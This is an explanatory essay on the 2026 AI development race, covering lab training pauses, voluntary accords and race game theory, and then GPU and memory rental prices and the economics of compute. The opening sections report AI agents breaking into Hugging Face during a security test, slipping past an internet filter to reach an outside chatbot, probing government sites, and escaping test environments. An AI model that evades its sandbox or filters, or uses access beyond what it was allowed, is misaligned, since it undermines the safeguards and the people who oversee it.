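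OpenAI then slowed down anyway. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

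Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The announcement gives no reason for that gap, though one would expect such a gap at a company in a hurry.

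The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and used an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, and during it OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops.

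The two training pauses lasted less than a month in total. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimated that Chinese models were roughly eight months behind the American leaders, so OpenAI risked little against Chinese developers by pausing. It risked more against Anthropic, because the same essay had described the contest between the two companies as too close to call. A simple race model predicts that a company in that position will not pause.

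The delay to GPT-6 Astra was short, however, and it was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the warning about its hacking abilities. It was so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for lack of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Anthropic slowed some of its work after finding that its models had got out of test environments in three incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, and paused training it considered inessential. This resembles the partial matching in Gan's model, where rivals respond to a company that slows down by slowing down too, but by less. Each company may equally have been reacting to its own accidents.

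Those accidents are probably the main reason the 2013 model fails here. Its teams face only one disaster, at the end, so they cannot learn from smaller ones. In 2026 developers had small disasters first, which drew attention from lawmakers and the press and gave developers more reason to be cautious.

### Models held back and promises made

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic both had much more powerful unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might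 hold back "even when it costs us".

Keeping a model off the market doesn't necessarily slow the race, though it does show some restraint because the company gives up sales. The developer can still use the unreleased model to write code and design experiments for the next one, and Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model also makes the race harder to follow, because outsiders can no longer tell from products and prices what the best systems can do.

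Executives were meanwhile asking for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He wanted the industry to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and noted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government help. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours.

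Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everybody equally tends to preserve the leader's position, so it is reasonable to suspect self-interest. Self-interest explains Altman's support less well, because OpenAI was losing ground.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

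In December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards. None of these deadlines had passed by early December. They cover safety checks, not the pace of development, so meeting them would be weak evidence that anyone had stopped racing. Auditors could still matter later, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can verify that its rivals have too.

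### A race, or only people racing?

Some writers accept this evidence of hurry but deny that AI is a race in the sense that matters. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives electricity as an example of a technology that wasn't a race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI rather than none.

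Alexander allows two exceptions. Arriving first would matter a great deal if AI could cross a threshold and improve itself enormously overnight, though he thinks the winner would almost certainly lose control of its AI because there would be no time to correct it between one level and the next. It would also be better if developers who knew how to make AI safe reached the dangerous level before careless ones, but nobody knew how to make it safe when he wrote.

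*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. If champions play chess as hard as they can where all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament. Grace also imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to do it before its enemies, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters to her because people use the need to win to excuse endangering others and not even trying to reach an agreement.

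The best reply is that a company can gain from speed even if countries and humanity do not. A fortune like Edison's is enough to motivate an investor. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how early success at OpenAI and Anthropic attracted money, customers and talented staff, which led to more success. It estimates that a lag of eight months is enough to make a product uncompetitive. Also, each of Grace's cities can stay safe by leaving its own horse outside, whereas an AI company that drops out of the race is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival.

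An example with invented numbers shows how much the incentive to race depends on the size of the danger. Two companies each decide whether to race to build the AI. If only one races, it is certain to win, and there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20 percent. Winning is worth 1 to a company, not winning 0, and a catastrophe −7. The table gives the average result for one company.

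| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| Company stops | −1.05 | 0 |

Each company does best by doing what its rival does, though racing is only slightly better than stopping when the rival races. Both would prefer the bottom right corner, where both stop, but either will race if it expects the other to. If a catastrophe counted as less than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, each company would race whatever the other did. Above 8 times, each would stop whatever the other did, and Grace would be right that a company that kept racing was simply making a mistake.

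All three kinds of company may look the same from outside while they are racing. The executives who called for a joint slowdown in September 2026 behaved as if their companies were in the middle range, but an executive who intended to race regardless could have said the same things. Whether they accept limits that others can check would be better evidence. The reply to Grace shows that racing can be rational for a company, but her warning against giving up on agreements still holds, because in the middle range both companies need an agreement.

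### Did predicting the race help to cause it?

In that middle range, a company that believes a forecast of a race has a reason to start racing. Altman's 2015 email is an early example. He wanted to found a new laboratory partly because he expected that Google would otherwise build powerful AI.

*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* argues more broadly that people who feared AI did much to speed it up. Christiano and Amodei helped invent a method of training language models on human feedback. They intended it to make AI safer, but it turned out to be essential for useful chatbots. A small group with similar worries worked out scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and so made huge training runs a less risky investment. The essay quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of Amodei's time at OpenAI, when Microsoft was about to deliver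 a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model, but many of his colleagues doubted this would work or preferred to scale up gradually.

He later left to found Anthropic, which he hoped would lead a "race to the top" in which companies copied one another's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that this strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he believes Anthropic's record justifies it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that its benefits outweighed its harms, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. He also considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

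It is hard to tell how much difference the worriers made, and *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* concedes that all this might have happened without them. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and enormous quantities of text were in digital form, so somebody would probably have built a profitable chatbot before long. The worriers may have brought the race forward by a few years, which is still a serious criticism of them if those years were needed for safety research.

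The essay suggests that they should have followed the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and at first urged his colleagues to keep quiet. But in 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team published their results on chain reactions despite Szilard's request. This approach works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it, and several laboratories were training language models by 2020.

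Predictions can also help people cooperate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In the invented example, a company that expects its rival to stop will stop too, so a credible forecast of restraint could be as self-fulfilling as a forecast of a race.

Someone who predicts a race and then joins it may turn out to be right partly because they helped cause it. Better evidence that the race was foreseeable comes from people like Sotala, who inferred from ordinary commercial incentives that companies would release their AI systems, and who did not help build them.

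## Chip and memory prices, 2023 to December 2026

By early 2023, AI companies were visibly pushing one another to move faster, yet the price of renting chips fell for most of the next two and a half years. If the companies' rivalry makes hardware more expensive, rental prices should have started climbing in about early 2023, but they rose steeply only in 2026. After reports of unsold servers in late November, it was unclear whether the rise was over.

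Most of the evidence concerns four Nvidia chips. The H100 was the main AI chip in the years after ChatGPT's release, and the H200 is a version with more memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell, which does the same work for much less money. Customers rent these chips from the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from smaller firms that specialise in AI chips (neoclouds).

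### The long fall

The first shortage came in 2023. H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and passed $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, as startup founders rushed to train models that would impress investors. The shortage was much milder for customers who could commit to a year. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' price history.

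The table gives SemiAnalysis' H100 rental prices in dollars per chip per hour, using the midpoint where SemiAnalysis publishes a range. On-demand customers rent without a commitment. The composite index combines contract and short-term prices, with extra weight on hyperscalers.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | | $6.62 |
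| April to June 2024 | $2.35 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| October to December 2024 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.91 |
| April to June 2025 | $1.95 | $2.75 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.60 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.60 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | Sold out | |

The one-year rent fell by 44 percent between early 2023 and October 2025 as supply caught up with demand. In the spring of 2025, SemiAnalysis counted about a hundred cloud providers competing for mostly the same customers and called it a buyers' market. DeepSeek's success that January raised H200 rents only briefly. Smaller firms made most of the price cuts. According to TrendForce's summary of a Financial Times report, the rent for one Nvidia chip fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged.

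Most people in the market expected prices to keep falling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in the spring of 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and H200. That October, Techzine ran an article headlined *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) recalls that financial analysts were criticising cloud companies for assuming that their chips would stay useful for six years. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data firm Silicon Data, remembers people asking her why anyone needed a price index for something that would get cheaper forever (theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*). Unlike the joke and the headline, these last two accounts date from after prices turned.

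### The rise of 2026

Demand for H100s held firm in late 2025. Some one-year contracts passed $2 in late January 2026, and by March the typical rent was nearly 40 percent above its October low. Chips were harder to find than these prices suggest. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

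Rents for newer chips rose much further. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reported that Blackwell rents had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, had raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three. The price-data firm Ornn recorded a B200 peak of $6.11 on 30 May, after which the rent slipped. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reports that in June traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, doubted that the rent would pass that peak. By early September it had.

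The next table lists three kinds of B200 price separately through 2026. The prices for completed rentals come from Ornn. The advertised rates are medians from AIMultiple, a research firm. Akash Network (2026) quotes the August median, and the November median appears in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026).

| 2026 | Multi-year contracts | Completed short-term rentals | Advertised on-demand rates |
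|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | | $2.31 | |
| Late April | | $4.95 | |
| 30 May | | $6.11 | |
| August to early September | | $6.38 | $6.22 |
| Early November | | | $7.99 |
| Late November | Reported falls of 20 to 40 percent | About 9 percent below early November | |
| Early December | | $8.92 | |

Rents for older chips rose less over the same months. AIMultiple's median for the H100 went from $3.38 in August to $3.92 in November, a 16 percent rise, compared with 28 percent for the B200. Over a full year, the H100's rent rose nearly 60 percent, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Around September, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* put the median asking price to buy a chip at $68,035 for a B300 and $40,555 for a new H100, both as part of eight-chip machines. A refurbished H100 cost $30,750, only 24 percent less than a new one.

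### Unsold servers

On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a summary of the report in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Eugene Cheah, the head of Featherless AI, had rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20 percent below October's average, so the steeper falls may not be typical.

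SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the new rate is about what SpaceX's biggest customers were already paying. The cut removed a premium that small customers had paid for scarce chips, so it is weaker evidence about rents in general. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive, which he has a commercial interest in saying. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Ornn's index had fallen 24 percent from its October peak for the B300 and 16 percent from its recent peak for the H200.

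On 4 December, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reported that hourly GPU rents were stable after one small drop, citing SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn. The B200 rented for $8.92 an hour, about 40 percent more than three months earlier. At such rents, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. During the 2023 shortage, according to Latent Space, this took up to a year and a half at $4.70 an hour.

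Hourly rents can hold steady while long contracts get cheaper if customers expect chips to be plentiful later. CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, explains how to infer that expectation from contracts of different lengths. Suppose a one-year contract costs $8 an hour and a two-year contract costs $7 an hour. Ignoring interest, the second year is priced at $6 an hour, because $8 and $6 average $7. A rate worked out this way shows the terms on which people will commit money, though CFA UK warns that it isn't simply a forecast.

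The pattern was the reverse in April, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later. The change since then makes sense if buyers expected more supply in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

Servers can also go unsold during a shortage of computing power, because chips need a building and electricity to run. 中财网 mentions the worry that chips will arrive faster than data centres can install them. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy 451 Research that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the servers due to ship. If buildings are the bottleneck, there could be a glut of uninstalled chips while rents are high for the chips that are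 running.

### Why the indices disagree

Computing power has no stock exchange. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, has observed that the market is fragmented and that prices form mainly in private deals between two parties, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026). Index makers therefore collect different evidence.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month for its one-year contract index and checks the answers against transactions, some of which it arranges itself. Most rental business is on contracts of six months or longer, so the survey covers the largest part of the market, though it relies on what people choose to report. Ornn uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Silicon Data's indices for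 the H100 and B200 measure hourly on-demand rents at neoclouds and leave out the hyperscalers. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes futures contracts that would use these indices. AIMultiple takes the median of advertised rates, which excludes negotiated deals. On 1 December, S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices, which cover four chips on two kinds of terms, in dollars per hour and dollars per million output tokens.

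These choices produce large differences. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. SpaceX asked about $5 for the H200s that Anthropic gave up, which is 23 percent below the market rate Parekh cites but 8 percent above AIMultiple's median. Prices for one type of chip vary widely even on a single day, and AIMultiple found H200s offered in November for $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. The cheap and expensive offers differ in networking, location and service, among other things.

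Advertised rates are particularly unreliable in a shortage. Providers usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for a long time, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes. This probably explains why the composite index in the H100 table falls from $2.84 to $2.80 while one-year contract prices rise 38 percent. The composite also excludes any input that jumps by an implausible amount, which protects it from errors but might delay its response to a real jump.

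Two price measures can even move in opposite directions for the same chip. Between mid-March and mid-April 2026, the advertised rental price of a B200 fell from about $6.66 to $5.88, according to *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), a research note from GPU Markets, a small index site. But the price of completed B200 rentals, as recorded by Ornn, more than doubled between early March and late April. The site attributes the divergence to long contracts that had absorbed the demand. Sellers who had been asking far too much may also have lowered their prices as the price of completed rentals rose, since the gap between the two measures shrank from more than $4 to about $1.

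An index can rise simply because the chips it counts have changed. The median rent for AIMultiple's group of newest chips rose 157 percent, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group's four chips had November medians of $0.72 (the RTX 5090, a gaming card), $2.92 (AMD's MI300X), $7.99 (the B200) and $9.32 (the B300), and the group median is halfway between the middle two. Without the B300, it would be $2.92. Neither the B300 nor the RTX 5090 was on sale in October 2024, so much of the increase could come from the arrival of new products. Tracking the rent of a single chip model avoids this problem.

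### Memory, phones and computers

Memory chips became scarce before AI chips did. SemiAnalysis writes that memory prices had already been rising fast for several quarters when they surged in January 2026. In the first quarter, contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in servers and computers, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Prices for LPDDR5, a low-power type common in phones, were on track to reach about four times theirs.

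Higher memory prices raise GPU rental prices indirectly, by making new servers more expensive. They don't add to the cost of running an H100 installed in 2023. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen, to protect their margins. In response, some cloud companies slowed or abandoned their plans, so the chips they would have offered never reached the rental market.

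The shortage also affected ordinary buyers of phones and computers. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites the market research firm IDC, which says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and personal computers to each fall about 14 percent. Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a larger share of their cost. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

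Rising hardware prices reached the most people through the phone market, but a phone buyer sees only the higher price, not its connection to competition between AI developers.

### AI demand and the other causes

IDC forecasts higher prices and lower sales for phones, which is typical of a shrinking supply. For AI chips, JPMorgan's figures imply that shipments grew 61 percent, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026. The cost of renting them also rose, so demand must have grown even faster than supply. The estimate dates from June, but only a very large error would reverse this conclusion.

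SemiAnalysis attributes the demand to several sources. The most visible was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs programs with little supervision. Image and video generators and free-to-download models also needed many chips, and newly funded AI laboratories competed for the same supply. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the rise in rents.

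Some of the demand was for chips that nobody needed yet. In early 2026 customers renting chips on demand kept them even after prices rose, because they might not get any more. AI laboratories renewed leases on old H100s for the same reason. Cloud companies ordered hardware early to avoid the next price rise, and their orders helped to cause it. CoreWeave's three-year minimum forced its customers to commit to more than they might have chosen. On 3 December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of startups quietly trying to rent out surplus servers. If hoarding helped to push rents up in the spring, the return of surplus chips to the market could push them down faster than the use of AI would justify.

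Tight credit can raise or lower chip rents, so its overall effect is hard to judge. 星島日報 reports a suggestion that it explains why H100 rents rose in the autumn while Nvidia's share price fell by almost half from its October high. A cloud company that cannot borrow cannot buy new chips, so its customers have to compete for the old ones. But 财联社 lists higher financing costs among the causes of the November fall, because AI developers who pay more to borrow can afford less computing. Both effects are plausible, and their relative strength may differ between an H100 rented by the hour and a five-year contract for thousands of B300s. Nvidia has also offered guarantees of up to $118 billion to support its cloud customers, which makes the effect of credit conditions even harder to isolate.

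The other cause 财联社 gives for the November fall is a new American export rule that stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Chips meant for South-East Asia can now go to American customers instead. A fall with this cause would not be evidence that developers had lost interest, since the Chinese demand still exists and the rule only keeps it out of the market. But the rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), and by then Ornn's B300 index had been falling since mid-October and its B200 index since about 8 November. Unless traders anticipated the rule, something else started the decline.

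### Prices as an early warning

To test whether rents could have given early warning of the AI race, suppose an observer decides to take the race seriously once the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 20 percent in six months. On SemiAnalysis' figures, the six-month rise was 19 percent in February 2026 and 34 percent in March, so the observer would have reached that decision in March 2026. That is more than three years after ChatGPT's release and 14 months after OpenAI moved up its releases in response to DeepSeek. A 10 percent threshold would have been met only a month earlier.

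Someone watching hourly chip rents might have become alarmed in 2023, when they rose above $8, but that was already after ChatGPT's release. Rents then fell for two years, and the observer would probably have concluded that the danger had passed, even though developers were raising their budgets and reacting to one another more openly than before.

An ageing chip's rent normally falls, so the speed of the fall may be a fairer test of scarcity. Epoch AI's figures for the P100 and GB300 imply that the cost of a fixed amount of computing has fallen by about a third a year since 2016. The one-year H100 rent fell by only about 21 percent a year from early 2023 to October 2025, which suggests that chips stayed somewhat scarce throughout that period. SemiAnalysis' composite index shows no sign of this scarcity, because it fell by about a third a year, as fast as the cost of computing. To find any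 sign of scarcity, an observer in 2025 would have needed to choose the one-year H100 rent over the composite index and correct for the normal fall in computing costs, and even then the sign would have been faint.

H100 rents rose in 2026, after coding agents had become useful to their first customers. Claude Code had been available since early 2025. Anthropic's sales would have been an earlier sign of this demand than rents. By the end of 2025 its revenue was running at $9 billion a year, while a one-year H100 contract still cost less than $1.80 an hour. The revenue rate then nearly tripled in a single quarter, to more than $25 billion, and rents rose in the same months.

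Even so, rents may have moved before most large companies paid attention. SemiAnalysis wrote that spring that coding agents were still a "quirky side story" to many of the 500 largest American firms. It cites no survey, and its staff use these tools heavily, so they may exaggerate how far ahead they are. If they are right, the general public could have learned from H100 rents, some months early, of a change that programmers had already experienced.

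Tunguz found a similar order in the B200 market, where every major model release since September 2025 came before or at the same time as a jump in rents. On this pattern, rents rise in response to new models and give no advance notice of them. The evidence is limited, though, because leading developers release models so often that almost any jump will fall close to a release. Tunguz also claims that short-term rents move about 90 days before contract prices, but this does not fit the H100. Prices for one-year H100 contracts had started to rise by January 2026, while on-demand prices still had not moved when the chips sold out.

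Memory prices were an earlier sign. They climbed steeply during 2025, while H100 rents were still falling and forecasters expected them to fall further. Memory has a long history of booms and gluts, so an observer would have had to guess that AI was the reason. Even so, a shortage of memory, which every AI server needs, would have been better evidence than rents for the H100, which had been on the market for three years.

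## Whether more useful AI makes computing dearer

Better software can make the same chip more valuable. H100 rental prices rose in 2026 after coding agents became useful, as one would expect if a chip's price depends on the work it can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in a July 2026 essay and thought much larger increases might follow.

### What a chip could earn

Patel reasoned that if one H100 could run an AI software engineer as capable as a human, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at the going rate for engineers, or about $28.50 an hour. Patel called this 15 times the spot price, which implies a spot price of about $1.90. One-year H100 contracts had cost $2.40 an hour in April, and the median advertised rate in August was $3.38. To reach $28.50, rents would have to rise about 12-fold from the April rate or 8-fold from the August rate.

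The figure is low in one respect, because a chip can work day and night. An engineer who earns $250,000 for about 2,000 hours costs $125 an hour, and at that rate a chip working nonstop at the same speed would do nearly $1.1 million of work a year. Carl Shulman had counted the hours this way in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He said an H100 cost about $30,000, which a skilled worker on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. A chip that could replace the worker would therefore pay for itself in under two weeks, and buyers would still want it at a much higher price. H100 rents were falling at the time, but Shulman was describing a world that already had human-level AI, not forecasting rents in 2026.

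Both calculations assume that one chip can do one person's work. Shulman thinks an H100 computes about as fast as a human brain but has less memory. In practice, many chips would share one large model and run it for many users at once, so "one engineer per chip" would be an average over a cluster.

AI labour was much cheaper than this in 2026. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated in March that a "digital employee" running on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $1,440 a month, or roughly $17,000 a year. Either such a system could not yet do an engineer's whole job or its users were keeping most of the value, and probably both were true.

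Computing has been getting cheaper relative to labour for a long time. A chart by Dror Poleg shows that the price of computing hardware has fallen sharply since 2010 while the cost of employing people has kept rising. Poleg warns that a unit of computation is not equivalent to an hour of work, so the gap doesn't measure how well machines can replace workers. Patel's argument applies only once machines can replace workers.

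### Three times the compute, ten times the revenue

Patel estimates that the leading developers' compute grows about threefold a year, and he breaks this growth into three factors:

- 1.4 from better chips
- 1.2 from new chip factories
- 1.8 from AI taking over production lines that used to make chips for phones and other devices

The three factors multiply to 3.02. Patel thinks none of them can rise much. New factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and he expects these to limit construction until at least 2030. The largest factor, AI's growing share of chip production, will also run out. On his figures, that share will go from 60 to 86 percent on one of the most advanced manufacturing processes by the end of 2027, and taking all the rest would then add only another 16 percent. Without that factor, compute would grow by 1.4 × 1.2, or about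 1.7-fold a year.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the same limit but gives a later date. It says the conventional view is that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. It also cites a forecast that AI will take 69 percent of memory production in 2027, so memory may run short first.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. Patel saw no deep reason why this had to continue, since another year of it would bring the company to about $1 trillion. But if revenue did grow tenfold again while compute tripled, he noted, each unit of compute would have to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue. Anthropic could use a larger share of its compute to serve customers, keep a larger margin, or pay more for compute and pass the cost on.

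Revenue = s × p × Q / (1 − m), where Q is the amount of compute, p is its price per unit, s is the share of it that serves customers, and m is the margin, the fraction of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. The table starts from round numbers close to Patel's estimates. In each row after the first, revenue grows tenfold while compute grows threefold.

| What changes | Share serving customers | Margin | Price of compute |
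|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% | 1 |
| Margin only | 50% | 94% | 1 |
| Price only | 50% | 80% | 3.3 |
| All compute serves customers, and price rises | 100% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Some of each | 60% | 85% | 2.1 |

Patel believed that all three changes were already under way. He estimated that Anthropic's margin was 40 percent in 2025 and that its margin on Fable, its leading public model, was probably more than 80 percent in 2026. An increase that large would by itself triple the revenue from each dollar spent on compute. But the second figure covers only one model, and Patel suspected that the margin was lower on the newest and most expensive chips. He also thought that the share of OpenAI's compute spending used to serve customers had risen from about a quarter in 2024 to a half or more.

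He doubted that either could go much further. A developer that stops training new models will soon be selling outdated ones, and he found margins of around 95% hard to believe. That leaves the price of compute to adjust. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11.20 per chip per hour. Patel said this was roughly twice the spot price, so the published indices may understate what the largest developers pay for big, secure clusters.

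The formula is an accounting identity, however, so it can't show that prices will rise. If revenue and compute both triple, nothing else has to change. If Anthropic takes customers from its rivals, its revenue can grow tenfold while the industry's grows much less. Expensive chips could also slow revenue growth by making AI too expensive for some customers.

### Wages and the price of compute

Patel infers the price of a chip from an engineer's salary, whereas Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the salary from the price of compute. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, either people or computers can do a given kind of work, and replacing one unit of human work takes α units of compute. He concludes that in the long run, people who do the same work as AI will earn α times the price of compute. Employers would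 use computers if people cost more than that, and would hire people to free up compute for other things if they cost less.

Suppose it takes ten H100-hours to replace one hour of an engineer's work. At $2.40 per H100-hour, the chips cost $24, so no employer wants to pay an engineer $125 for that hour. Employers bid for chips and need fewer engineers, so chip rents rise and wages fall until the hourly wage is ten times the rent. The wage could then be $125 and the rent $12.50, or the wage $30 and the rent $3, because only the ratio is fixed. Patel's calculation assumes that only the rent changes.

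Restrepo makes the strong assumptions that AI will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, including care and physical work (by controlling machines), that compute will grow without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling every input doubles output. People may keep some jobs that aren't worth automating, and these pay less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. Labour's share of income goes to zero, but wages as a whole don't fall below their level before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

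In this model, the real price of compute eventually settles at a constant level. Its path there depends on whether automation is limited by chips or by methods. If the methods already exist but chips are scarce, each new batch of chips goes to a slightly less valuable use, so the price falls smoothly. If chips are plentiful but methods are lacking, the price can jump when a new method arrives. Restrepo expects that the actual path could mix the two.

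On this account, rising rents can't be explained by a shortage of chips alone, which would keep rents high but falling slowly as supply grew. The rent of an unchanged chip rises only if valuable new uses appear faster than new chips do. The arrival of coding agents fits this pattern well.

### Who keeps the gain

One reader of Patel's essay objected that it confuses value with price. Even if an H100 does $250,000 worth of engineering a year, its rent depends on whether the gain goes to chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers or customers.

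Suppose five developers can each run an AI engineer on a chip that costs $3 an hour, and customers would pay up to $28.50. If there are enough chips for everyone, the developers undercut one another until the price is a little over $3, and the customers keep nearly all the gain. If there are chips for only a tenth of the customers, the customers outbid one another, and the price settles at what the last one served is willing to pay. So the objection is right when chips are plentiful but much weaker when they are scarce.

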